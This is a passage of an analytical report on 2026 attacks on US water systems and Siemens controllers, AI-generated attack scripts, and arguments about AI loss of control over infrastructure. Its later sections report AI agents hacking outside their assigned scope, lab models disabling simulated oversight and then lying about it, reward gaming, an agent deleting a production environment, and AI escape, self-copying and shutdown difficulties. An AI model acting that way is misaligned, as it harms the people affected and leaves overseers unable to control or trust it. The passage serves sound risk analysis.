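Anthropic argues that defenders will benefit most in the long run. Developers will be able to run a model over their code before releasing it, leaving fewer flaws for attackers to find. Defenders also have the source code and can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while an attacker has to find one that nobody has fixed. Anthropic accepts that the period before then is dangerous, because people are finding flaws faster than they patch them.

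The Firefox and Claude Security figures are good evidence that a well-staffed developer can find and fix flaws faster than was possible before. They don't show that flaws are running out. To show that, researchers would need to search the same code again with a stronger model and find far fewer flaws, but Anthropic's May figures come mostly from first searches. Developers also keep introducing flaws as they write new code.

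The evidence that industry cannot keep up with the fixes is stronger for writing patches than for installing them in plants. The 75 patches from 530 reports and the maintainers' requests to slow down show that maintainers were overloaded in May. Nobody in Project Glasswing has published how many of the resulting patches reached a pump station or a substation. The best evidence about plants is older, such as the outdated firmware that Rodda and Mavroudis found on exposed devices. The owners of those devices were already behind on updates before AI increased the number of patches.

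Both claims can be right about different equipment. Phones, browsers and cloud services install fixes quickly, so their users will probably become safer within a few years. Industrial controllers stay in service for decades, and better code in controllers sold in 2027 won't protect one that a utility installed in 2015. The utility may even be worse off for a long time, because every patch for newer equipment with the same components shows attackers a flaw that the old controller still has.

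AI could shorten the delay at plants too. A model might compare a patch with a plant's configuration and identify which functions engineers need to retest, or draft tests to run on a spare controller. This would save staff time, but it would not bring forward a yearly shutdown, and a person would still have to approve any change to a safety system.

Anthropic advises defenders to rely more on measures that work even when a patch is late, such as safer default settings, two-factor login, and logs that help staff notice an intruder. This advice is probably more useful to plants than the discovery of more flaws. According to Matthews, John Hultquist of Google says attackers still mostly exploit known, unfixed problems, only faster and on a larger scale. In OT, many of those problems are default passwords and controllers that accept commands from anyone who can connect to them. A utility can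 change the password or take the controller off the public internet without waiting for a manufacturer, and usually without stopping the pumps.

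## Summer 2026: attacks on US water systems and Siemens controllers

In late July 2026, intruders locked American water operators out of controllers that their utilities had left on the public internet. Three weeks later, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against controllers made by the German company Siemens. The published evidence links AI only to the Siemens activity, and the agencies reported no damage from it. Some news coverage merged the two stories, which made it look as if AI had shut down water plants.

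### The lockouts

A coordinated cyberattack affected more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July, according to the state's IT agency (Water Technology, *Minnesota Water Systems Hit by Coordinated Cyberattack*). CISA said attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed water and wastewater systems nationwide that month (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). Those systems were in at least 12 states, including Michigan, Georgia and New Jersey (SecureWorld, *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*).

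The fullest official description is a 30 July notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The intruders connected to two models of small Rockwell controller, the MicroLogix 1100 and 1400. They changed the controllers' network addresses, which cut them off from the SCADA system. They then turned on password protection, which implies that some owners had never done so, and set their own passwords, which kept staff from changing the addresses back. Other devices apparently still had their default passwords, according to *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (McLaughlin, 2026).

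A controller can keep running its program after this, but the program may need a reading from elsewhere. The tank that a pump fills can be several kilometres away, with its level sensor connected to a different controller. If the readings stop arriving, the pump may stay off until the pressure drops or stay on until the tank overflows. The FBI and EPA don't explain what happened at individual sites, but utilities reported both loss of pressure and flooding.

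Loss of pressure is a health risk because it can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. Officials in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, issued a brief boil-water notice after a pumping station failed overnight. Such notices are precautions, and nobody has found that the attacks made any water dangerous to drink.

The effects varied between towns. Some of the controllers only monitored equipment, so losing them did not stop anything. Plymouth, Minnesota, had communication problems at two water towers and several sewage pumping stations, but kept them running by hand, according to The Hacker News (2026). South St. Paul and Maple Plain also maintained service, though Maple Plain declared a local emergency. CISA said that none of the attacks caused significant disruption, but Rob Lee, the head of Dragos, told McLaughlin that he couldn't recall so many targets suffering operational effects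 at once.

One method could work at so many sites partly because their networks were alike. SecureWorld describes controllers wired directly to cellular modems that anyone on the internet could reach. The FBI and EPA found that outside contractors had provided similar setups to several victims, so the attackers' next target probably had the same weakness.

The intruders still had many potential targets. CyberScoop's *Despite federal warnings, thousands of U.S. industrial controllers used in water systems* reports an August scan that found about 4,400 exposed Rockwell controllers, 22 of them in cities where water systems had just been attacked. That total is probably too high, for the reasons Cheek gives for other large counts. But even Cheek's lower estimate, which covers all industries, is many times the number of water systems that CISA counted.

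### Two hours in Braham

Braham, a Minnesota city of about 1,700 people, has described its outage in more detail than most. On the morning of Monday 27 July, an operator found the pump at the water treatment plant wasn't working. The intruders had interfered with the computers that control the city's well and plant. Crews took the plant offline to look for the cause, and the city asked residents to use less water while it drew on what was stored in a local tank.

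Workers then took manual control of the pump. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that the plant had been offline for nearly two hours. It dates the outage to 13 July. That is probably a mistake, since it is two weeks before the attack on the rest of the state and the other accounts point to 27 July.

*Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) credits the water tower with saving the supply. Water in a raised tank flows to homes by gravity, so a stopped pump does not matter until the tank runs low. If 1,700 people each use 400 litres a day, the town uses about 28,000 litres an hour. A tower holding 200,000 litres would last about seven hours, and a two-hour outage would use less than a third of it. The same kind of failure could be serious if it began late at night with the tank half empty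 and nobody checked the plant until morning.

Returning to normal operation took much longer than restoring the water. About a week after the attack, the city still had the plant disconnected from the internet and was running it by hand, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). Workers had to be inside the plant to adjust the treatment, and the public works department had two people. Mayor Nate George said that another employee or new security technology would strain the city's budget.

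Braham removed the exposure quickly but lost the remote control that saves a small department time. CISA's summary of the national campaign also mentions "sustained manual operations", which suggests that other utilities had the same problem.

### A second wave

The July attacks hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries, in oil and gas and manufacturing as well as water, but researchers did not publicly describe this part of the attacks until December. NPR's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026) reports that Dragos found the evidence in files released by the American Reckoning, a self-described hacktivist group, and judged the files genuine.

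Shortly after the lockouts, attackers launched a second wave against a different type of controller, using a program that Dragos calls TURNTAG. The program sent commands directly to controllers on the open internet, without needing a stolen password. Dragos considers it unsophisticated and counts it as the tenth kind of malware aimed at industrial control systems since the discovery of Stuxnet in 2010.

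The attackers tried to disable alarms and push equipment towards its limits, but Dragos thinks they understood little about the processes they were interfering with. NPR mentions explosions and environmental accidents only as future possibilities. Changing settings is still worse than a lockout in one respect, because operators notice a lockout at once but may miss a changed setting unless they check it and remember the old value.

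### The advisory of 19 August

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), published in 2026 by the National Security Agency, CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the EPA, is the clearest official statement that attackers are using AI against industrial controllers. It reports that unnamed attackers were using AI-generated scripts for "reconnaissance and capability development" against Siemens controllers in the United States.

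The attackers use search services that catalogue internet-exposed devices to find controllers with old software or weak protection. They then have an AI model write scripts that use a free, public library to communicate with Siemens equipment. The scripts can read and change a controller's settings and program. They look like ordinary monitoring software, which reads many of the same values, so a security team may not notice them.

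The agencies are less certain about the purpose. They report that the attackers had read and written data on controllers, "potentially" to learn about them, to test tools or to prepare for later disruption. They assess that the activity is probably long-term reconnaissance in preparation for causing physical effects. The advisory lists safety accidents and damaged equipment among the possible consequences of unauthorised access, but it does not describe any case in which the attackers stopped a plant.

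It also describes no new flaw. The attackers relied on known vulnerabilities, missing or default passwords, and controllers that their owners had exposed or failed to segment. A script may not need a flaw if the controller has no password, so the agencies' term "exploitation scripts" probably makes some of these programs sound more advanced than they were. The public library already handles the specialised part, communicating with the controller, and a good programmer could presumably write the rest without AI.

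The agencies say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools. They give no measurements and do not explain how they knew that AI had generated the scripts. The evidence may be secret, since the NSA is an intelligence agency. The claim is still credible, because Claude did similar programming for the intruder at Monterrey. That intruder never got into the control system, whereas the agencies describe attackers reading and writing data on real controllers. Even a test on a real controller can be dangerous, since one test ruined Forescout's controller.

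Siemens told the trade publication Smart Industry in an email on 21 August that the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities and that attackers were using new techniques against misconfigured or insecurely operated equipment. A spokesman confirmed that these techniques included the AI-generated code, according to Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*.

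This is accurate, but emphasizing misconfiguration favors Siemens, because misconfiguration is usually the fault of an owner or contractor. The advisory also warns about critical and high-severity vulnerabilities in the controllers themselves. Siemens has fixes for known flaws, but they do little for a plant that can't install them until its next shutdown.

### No sign of AI in the water attacks

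None of the published accounts of the July attacks shows that the attackers used AI. The FBI and EPA do not mention AI and had seen the lockouts only on Rockwell controllers, whereas the August advisory is about Siemens equipment. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) links the July attacks to the advisory by saying that the AI-generated script targeted a device that had played a key role in the water attacks. This is true only in that both devices were PLCs.

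The table separates four sets of activity that news reports have tended to combine.

| Activity | Controllers | What attackers did | Reported use of AI | Formal US attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| campaign since March 2026 | Rockwell, Schneider Electric and Siemens | changed programs, disabled alarms | none | group affiliated with Iran |
| lockouts, late July | Rockwell MicroLogix | changed addresses and passwords | none | none |
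| second wave, July | a different type from the first wave | changed settings with TURNTAG | none | none |
| Siemens activity, August advisory | Siemens S7 | scanned controllers, tested tools | AI-generated scripts | none |

The lack of evidence that the July attackers used AI is only weak evidence that they worked without it. Investigators can tell from a locked controller that someone changed its password, but not whether an AI model helped that person find the device or learn the software. Dragos has files from the July attackers, as it did from the Monterrey intruder, but NPR's account of the files mentions AI only as a general trend.

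The lockouts were also simple to carry out. The attackers had to find an exposed controller, connect to it and change two settings, then repeat this for the next one. AI could have sped this up, but so could a conventional script. Without evidence that the attackers used AI, there is no reason to prefer the more complicated explanation.

### The British power plant

On 22 August, the Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, leading to a four-day shutdown around the time the American water attacks began. According to Sabin, the newspaper also said Britain's wider power supply was not affected. Sabin mentions no confirmation from the British government or the plant's owner.

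Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks told Sabin that it was not known what type of plant was attacked or which devices the hackers had accessed. It is also unclear whether the hackers stopped the plant or the owner shut it down as a precaution. If the owner shut it down, the incident is much weaker evidence of the attackers' abilities. Mueller had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind the British and American incidents. The timing makes that a reasonable guess, but it is weak evidence by itself.

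Later research makes the Telegraph's account somewhat more plausible. In November, *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), by Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that an Iran-linked group had targeted energy organisations in Britain as well as America. Its summary does not mention a power plant shutdown, though, so the account still rests on a single newspaper report.

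### Who was responsible

The group in Unit 42's report is CyberAv3ngers, which US agencies link to the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The FBI describes CyberAv3ngers as a persona, a public name used by people working for the Guard. The group carried out the 2023 attack on the pumping station at Aliquippa. In the same campaign, it compromised at least 75 devices in the United States made by the Israeli company Unitronics and left a message calling Israeli-made equipment a legitimate target.

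The agencies began warning about newer Iranian activity in April 2026 and updated their advisory on 22 July, four days before the Minnesota attacks. According to FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a group affiliated with Iran had been connecting to exposed controllers since at least March, using the manufacturers' own programming software. It copied the controllers' project files, which contain the program and settings, and in some cases altered them. Some changes disabled alarms and automatic shutdowns, so equipment could enter an unsafe state without triggering an alarm or shutting down. In one case, the attackers left the normal program working but added instructions that overrode its safe limits.

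This took more care than changing a password and shows some understanding of the victim's process. The agencies do not say that the same people carried out the July lockouts. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) cites several unnamed officials in reporting an intelligence assessment that Iran was likely responsible. By December, the US government had not formally accused anyone, although NPR found that most experts considered Iran the most likely culprit.

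Private researchers disagree about which group is responsible. *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) describes the activity Unit 42 found as a new campaign by the hackers behind the earlier attacks on American water utilities. Dragos attributes the second wave of July to a separate group that it calls STRUVITE. Dragos sees technical overlap between STRUVITE and CyberAv3ngers but no clear link, and does not attribute STRUVITE to any country. The American Reckoning's separate name is not much evidence either way, because CyberAv3ngers was itself a persona.

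December reports described a renewed campaign, but Unit 42 calls it a "sustained campaign", which suggests continuing activity more than a new wave. IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) says the group spent 18 months building up and rotating more than 65 rented servers. The servers carried commercial engineering software, and the group needed no custom malware. Unit 42 relies on CISA's reporting for the claim that attackers rewrote safety logic, so it doesn't independently confirm the government's account.

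The attacks have escalated since 2023, but the change is less sharp than Unit 42 and Geller suggest. Both describe a shift from defacing screens in 2023 to sabotaging safety controls in 2026, but the agencies say that in the 2023 campaign the group had already replaced the legitimate programs on Unitronics controllers with malicious ones. The range of manufacturers and the deliberate interference with alarms and shutdowns seem new.

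On the public evidence, an Iranian operation is the best explanation for the lockouts, and the war between Iran and the United States gives Iran a motive. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, told McLaughlin that Iran wanted to undermine trust in the government and show it could cut off water to military bases and data centres. An unnamed expert called the attacks opportunistic, which fits the victims better than Braun's account does. Braham is an unlikely military or economic target, but attackers trying every exposed controller of one model would eventually reach it.

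### Volt Typhoon and quiet access

The July attackers revealed their presence when they locked out the operators. Other groups try to gain and keep access without disturbing anything, so that they can disrupt the system later. This is called pre-positioning. US officials have warned for years that Volt Typhoon, a group linked to China, has been hiding in American infrastructure for this purpose. McLaughlin reports concern that China could use the access during a conflict, such as an invasion of Taiwan.

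In August 2026, US authorities disrupted another China-backed operation. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) cites court records describing a years-long campaign against targets including the Department of Energy and power companies. The hackers worked through other people's compromised internet-connected devices, which can make an intruder's traffic look like it comes from an ordinary home or office.

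This operation does not prove that the hackers were planning sabotage. A power company has plenty of information worth stealing, and hackers begin by getting in quietly whether they want to spy or cause a blackout. Jones does not identify the operation as Volt Typhoon's. Taking away the devices makes the hackers' work harder but does not necessarily remove them from the networks they had already entered.

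NCC Group (2026), a security consultancy, says state hackers in the energy sector moved from espionage to pre-positioning in late 2025. That date is too late for Volt Typhoon, since American warnings about the group began years earlier. More states may now be pre-positioning, or more companies may have noticed it.

Pre-positioning is probably more dangerous than lockouts, though there is less evidence about it. Braham's operator found the stopped pump within hours, and the city then disconnected the plant. A hidden intruder can study a system for months and attack when it would do the most damage, and few OT networks have monitoring that might detect one. How much harm such an attack would cause is unknown, because Volt Typhoon is not publicly known to have used its access to shut down a utility.

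The Siemens activity may be an early stage of the same thing. The agencies list pre-positioning among the possible purposes, and the attackers disguised their scripts to stay unnoticed. Brian Proctor, the head of Frenos, called the activity "the first half of an effects operation" and said the second half was easy by comparison (Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). He is partly right. Finding and mapping controllers is much of the work, but the second wave of July suggests that attackers can reach thousands of devices and still not know what to do with them.

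### A new threat or old neglect

The July lockouts were almost entirely the result of long-standing neglect. The intruders exploited controllers on the open internet, often with no password or a default one. The agencies had repeated their warning about exposed controllers only days before. If the owners had put the controllers behind a secure gateway, this method would have failed whether or not the attackers had AI. Ryan Pearson of Dragos told NPR that large-scale disruption "now depends on exposure, not skill".

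Calling small towns neglectful is slightly unfair. Remote access let a department of two people look after a plant without being there all day, and a town may not have the money to secure that access properly. Brandon Huston, of the Minnesota Wastewater Operators Association, told McLaughlin that he had kept such technology out of his own system because protecting it would take too much time, money and expertise. Neglect better describes the government's part, since efforts to require basic security from water utilities had failed.

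But the exposure had existed for years, so it doesn't explain why so many attacks came in 2026. AI is one possible explanation, since models had become much better at hacking by then. War with Iran is another, and it fits the lockouts better because the suspected attacker had a motive and the method didn't require AI. The rise in attacks therefore isn't evidence of AI's effect.

The case for a new AI threat rests mainly on the Siemens advisory. Even in that case, the experts Sabin interviewed said that AI was reducing the time and knowledge needed to exploit existing weaknesses, but had not fundamentally changed how hackers break in. Most of them work for companies that sell security products and could benefit from overstating the threat, but their claim is modest. It also matches the advisory, which describes AI-written code, known flaws and weak passwords.

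Making attacks take less time and skill still matters a great deal when thousands of controllers are exposed. Suppose a skilled person needs a week to write a tool for each brand of controller. An attacker will probably concentrate on the most common brands, which gives owners of unusual equipment some protection. If a model can write each tool in an afternoon, the attacker can cover many more brands, and people without the skill can carry out attacks too. Small utilities whose staff thought nobody would bother to attack them lose the most from this change.

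AI could do more than speed up attacks if attackers used it to read stolen project files. These files may contain the plant-specific details that ZionSiphon's developers lacked, and models are good at reading unfamiliar code. The group in the July advisory was already copying such files, though the agencies do not report that it used AI to read them. If attackers did use AI this way and then changed the right settings at many plants, much of the damage would be due to AI, even though long-standing neglect of security would still have let them in.

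## AI agents acting without instruction, and AI in the control room

People decided to launch every publicly known attack on a power or water system, even when an AI model chose some of the steps. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into an outside company's systems without being told to, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). British testers also saw models act outside their permitted scope that month, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Neither case involved a power or water plant.

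Some people took these events as a sign of much worse to come. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) lists attacks on electrical grids, water and transport among the possible results.

Others blamed ordinary carelessness. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents had done what their training rewarded and that the test environments were badly secured. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the OpenAI case negligence. They may well be right about the cause, but weak security is also common in infrastructure, so the risk there remains.

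### The argument in five steps

Journalists usually say an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was given, which is the meaning Veiga (2026) gives in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, reserves "loss of control" for the far more serious case in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The July cases fall well short of that.

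The same assessment names three conditions for loss of control. An AI needs the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The opportunity depends partly on what the AI is connected to, and energy grids are one of the examples. Applied to infrastructure, the argument has five steps:

1. An AI pursues a goal that nobody intended.
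2. It reaches the control systems of power stations, waterworks or similar plants.
3. It understands the physical process well enough to do serious harm.
4. The damage outlasts people's ability to run the plants by hand.
5. People cannot switch the AI off without losing services they need.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that evidence for one step in such a chain does not support the others. The July events are mostly evidence of unintended behaviour and show nothing about physical processes or manual operation. Even if all five steps happened, the result might be a terrible disaster that people recover from. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish this from extinction, irreversible collapse and a permanent loss of human influence, each of which needs further argument.

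Long chains also magnify disagreement. If one person gives each step in a five-step chain a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and another gives each step 30 percent, their estimates for the whole chain should be about 17 percent and 0.2 percent, a roughly seventyfold difference. In practice, a person's estimates for the different steps will tend to be high or low together, because an AI that can hide an unwanted goal from its developers is probably also good at working out how a plant operates. Much of the dispute is therefore about how capable AI will become.

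### Goals nobody intended

Training can go wrong in at least two ways. Developers may reward something that only resembles what they want. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Similarly, if a plant rewarded an AI for reducing low-pressure alarms, the AI might learn to change the alarm threshold instead of the pressure. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

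In laboratory tests, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have also disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.

This is good evidence that models sometimes do things nobody wanted, but much weaker evidence that a model would secretly pursue an unwanted goal for months. The agents in the July cases were pursuing goals that people had set, as the sceptics told Ortutay, but used methods that nobody wanted. That difference matters little to a company that has just been hacked, but it matters for the most alarming scenarios, which require an AI that keeps pursuing its goal. An agent that uses a forbidden method to finish a task has no obvious reason to continue once the task is over.

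Such an AI would also need a reason to attack a plant. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce the risks of AI, accepts that an AI might have no clear motive to hack a hospital. He finds it easier to imagine a human adversary using AI against infrastructure for money or in a political conflict. That seems the more likely danger in the near term, and it matches the attacks seen so far. Still, an AI could do harm without meaning to attack, for example if it treated the plant's safety limits as an obstacle to the job its owner had given it.

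### Reaching a plant and understanding it

Reaching the industrial controls is probably the easiest part of an attack. Many are exposed to the internet, and at Monterrey, Claude singled out an industrial gateway without being asked. Controls on a well-segmented plant network are much harder to reach, unless the owner has deliberately connected an AI to them.

Sceptics have a better case on the difficulty of understanding the process, because plants differ. The numbering of controller settings, for example, varies from plant to plant, and ZionSiphon's makers could only guess at it. NotPetya could use the same few methods on many Windows networks, but to raise the chlorine in a thousand towns, an AI would have to work out how each town's plant operates.

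An AI could learn how each individual plant works. Human experts in industrial sabotage are scarce, but a model can run in many copies. If one copy needs a day to understand a waterworks, a thousand copies can study a thousand waterworks in a day, so variety between plants adds more to the computing power an attacker needs than to the time. Plants are also less varied than they look, since the same contractors install similar equipment in many towns.

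This reply depends on a model being able to learn how a plant works just by observing it. An AI can learn a lot from documents and readings, but at some point it has to change something and see what happens. On live equipment, that can alert the operators or ruin the device, as it did in Forescout's test. The differences between plants therefore make precise sabotage of many at once very difficult, even for a capable AI, but they give much less protection against crude disruption such as the lockouts of July 2026.

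Sceptics can no longer safely rely on the argument that AI agents are unable to work independently for long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that agents could not yet do so, because they lost track of longer tasks and often failed to adapt to obstacles. Within a few months, AISI was reporting models that reliably completed hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, though that is still far from running a secret campaign for a year.

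### Whether the damage would last

Almost all the blackouts and water outages that hackers have caused ended within hours or days. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, accept this record and add a recent example, the brief loss of power in Caracas as American forces entered Venezuela. They argue that defenders had time to recover because human teams could develop only so many targets and run only so many operations at once. With AI, attackers might strike faster than crews can repair, and damage that is reversible at any single site would become permanent in practice. They propose measuring this risk by comparing the speed of attack with the speed of recovery.

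A modest increase in an attacker's speed can turn brief outages into a lasting shortage. Suppose repair crews can restore 15 pumping stations a day. If an attacker disables 10 a day, each is back within about a day. If the attacker disables 20, the number out of service grows by 5 a day and reaches 150 after a month.

But the calculation assumes that a restored station is as easy to attack as it was before. The city of Braham kept its water plant off the internet after the July attack, so the attackers could no longer reach it. If crews disconnect every station as they restore it, the attacker eventually runs out of targets, however fast the AI is. This defense then depends on how long people can run all those stations by hand. Bahrami and colleagues say little about this when they set out their thesis. Several of them work for companies that build AI hacking tools or sell security products.

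A crew cannot run a burnt-out transformer by hand. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and replacing one can take many months. An attack that wrecked dozens of them could leave a region short of power for a long time, and people would die for lack of water, heating and medical care. But the attacker would need the detailed knowledge of protection systems that Sandworm lacked in 2016. Sienicki and Sienicki also point out that anyone claiming such an attack threatens humanity as a whole would have to explain why scattered populations in very different circumstances could not adapt.

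### Why there is no single switch

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that powerful AI runs across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut it down. OpenAI is working towards shutdown procedures that would operate without a person in severe cases.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, examines what would happen if the United States had to stop an AI that had escaped its operator. It describes a range of responses, ordered from the most precise to the crudest.

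| Response | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| watch for suspicious activity | developer or deployer | the AI conceals what it is doing |
| cut its network access and logins | developer or cloud company | it has accounts nobody knows about |
| shut down the model | developer | copies are running on other people's computers |
| shut down the data centre | data centre operator | the operator refuses or cannot be reached |
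| force networks to disconnect it | internet companies | one missed connection is enough |
| cut the electricity | utility or government | backup power keeps it going, or it runs abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data centre's power at short notice. Even if officials did, the data centre might keep running on backup power, as data centres did in two recent cases when they lost their grid connection. Cutting power is most useful against a moderately dangerous AI running on computers that can be located. It is unlikely to work if the AI can move to new computers faster than officials can issue an order.

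Experts disagree about how easily an AI could move to other computers. Aguirre imagines one renting computers from a company that does not know what it is hosting. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that this is "completely unrealistic" because the best models need massive data centres to run. He also said the fear would be more realistic if there were evidence that models can copy themselves to other systems. The Toronto worm provides some, at least for small models on a deliberately weak network. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so many smaller sites could host one. Thickstun's objection about size is sound for a home computer or a water plant's server, but less convincing for the growing number of commercial data centres.

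### Stopping an AI that people depend on

Measures strong enough to stop an AI that has spread widely could do much of the harm they were meant to prevent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that containment has to target what an advanced AI needs to operate, including data centres, networks, and power generation and distribution. Vermeer, of the research organisation RAND, examines three more extreme options: releasing specialised AI to fight the rogue one, shutting down the global internet, and setting off a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy, typically from a nuclear explosion, that damages electronics. A pulse or an internet shutdown would also disrupt hospitals and waterworks.

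*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes how operators may refuse to take an AI offline, even when they know they should, because an essential service has come to depend on it. The refusal could be reasonable in the moment. If switching off a suspicious AI would certainly cut the water to a city tonight, and leaving it on might cause something worse next month, many managers would leave it on.

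*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, each with different participants who had relevant experience and played senior American security officials. They first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through the world's computer systems. The agents controlled robots, drones, and some water and power supplies.

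The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. Many thought an AI that had spread so far might be nearly impossible to stop. They wanted backup systems for infrastructure, secure communications, and a plan written before the crisis. The exercise can't show that an AI could take over a water supply, because the scenario assumed that it had. It is more useful as a reminder that officials would lose time working out who was attacking them.

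Backup systems are the best answer to dependence. If a plant can run without AI, its owner can switch the AI off and no longer faces the dilemma at that plant. Most water and power plants could probably run without AI in 2026, because few rely on advanced AI to operate. Of the five steps, dependence is the one utilities have the most power to prevent.

### An AI needs electricity too

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, also objects that for an AI "murdering all humans is suicide", because the AI runs on electricity from a grid and would soon lose power without people to run the power stations.

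How long this protection lasts depends on when machines can do the work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI and robots could keep power stations, mines and chip factories running, and keep expanding, if every human died. Cotra thinks they will more likely than not be able to do this within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years and guesses it will take about fifty.

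Cotra expects smarter models to make existing robot bodies much more useful. Lee doubts the bodies are good enough, since robots break down, cost a lot to repair and have clumsy hands. Lee also points to unwritten knowledge. If everyone in the chip industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of that knowledge by then because it is profitable, and that very capable models could work out the rest by trial and error. Both agree that AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces well before it could do without them, though Lee thinks it would still need tens of millions of workers.

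An AI's need for electricity is a strong reason to doubt that it would deliberately destroy the whole grid in the next few years, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would carry out smaller attacks. An AI running in Virginia does not need Poland's power stations, and it could threaten a grid to get something without intending to destroy it. The argument also applies only to an AI that plans ahead. Concern for its own power supply would not stop an AI from damaging a grid by mistake while pursuing a narrow task.

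A rogue AI might be able to run for some time on a few data centres with solar panels, so some people argue that it would not need to keep the grid going. But its survival would then depend on building a chip industry before its computers wore out, which looks like a poor plan for an AI that could wait until people had built the robots.

### Giving AI a role in the plant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI undermines its supervisors, from passive loss of control, in which people gradually rely on AI so heavily that they have control in name only. The passive kind can happen without a rogue AI or a break-in. Owners give AI access to the plant to save money, and over the years they lose the ability to run the plant without it.

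BlueDot Impact argues that as attacks get faster, operators will have only minutes to decide what to do and may have to leave critical decisions to defensive AI. If someone had tampered with that AI during training, attackers could use it to get in.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and the Australian government's cyber centre (ASD's ACSC), issued joint advice titled *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. It covers machine learning, including AI agents and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The agencies first ask owners to consider whether they need AI or whether an established tool would do.

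The agencies' examples suggest that AI mostly advises at present. Some modern PLCs run small models that detect unusual readings or balance loads. Higher up in the control system, models check SCADA data for early signs of equipment failure, or use the historian's records to predict when a pump will need maintenance. Some manufacturers build in models that predict how a grid's frequency will change. LLMs are typically used in the business network, on data copied out of the plant. The agencies mix established uses with potential ones and give no numbers, so their list does not show how many utilities let AI operate equipment.

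The agencies are wary of that step. They write that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. These models can invent plausible readings, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same situation may not produce the same answer twice. That is tolerable in a chatbot but alarming in a valve controller. The agencies also advise owners to:

- limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision
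- send data out of the plant network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent way in
- make sure the plant can revert to ordinary automation or manual operation
- negotiate the right to switch off AI features that a manufacturer has built into its equipment

The last of these matters because some built-in AI needs an internet connection. A utility that has just taken its controllers offline could buy a new one whose AI works only online.

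The differences between plants also make it hard to adopt AI safely. Each plant has its own mixture of old equipment, protocols and custom-built systems, and there are few records of emergencies. A model may therefore work well on ordinary days but be least reliable in an emergency, when operators most need it. It can also become less reliable as the plant changes.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that in December 2025 an Amazon AI agent called Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment of Cost Explorer, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. The paper calls this a major regional outage of Amazon's cloud, which looks exaggerated, since Cost Explorer is a tool customers use to track their spending. Deleting something and starting again can be a sensible way to repair software, but at a waterworks it could mean stopping every pump.

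### The person who is supposed to be watching

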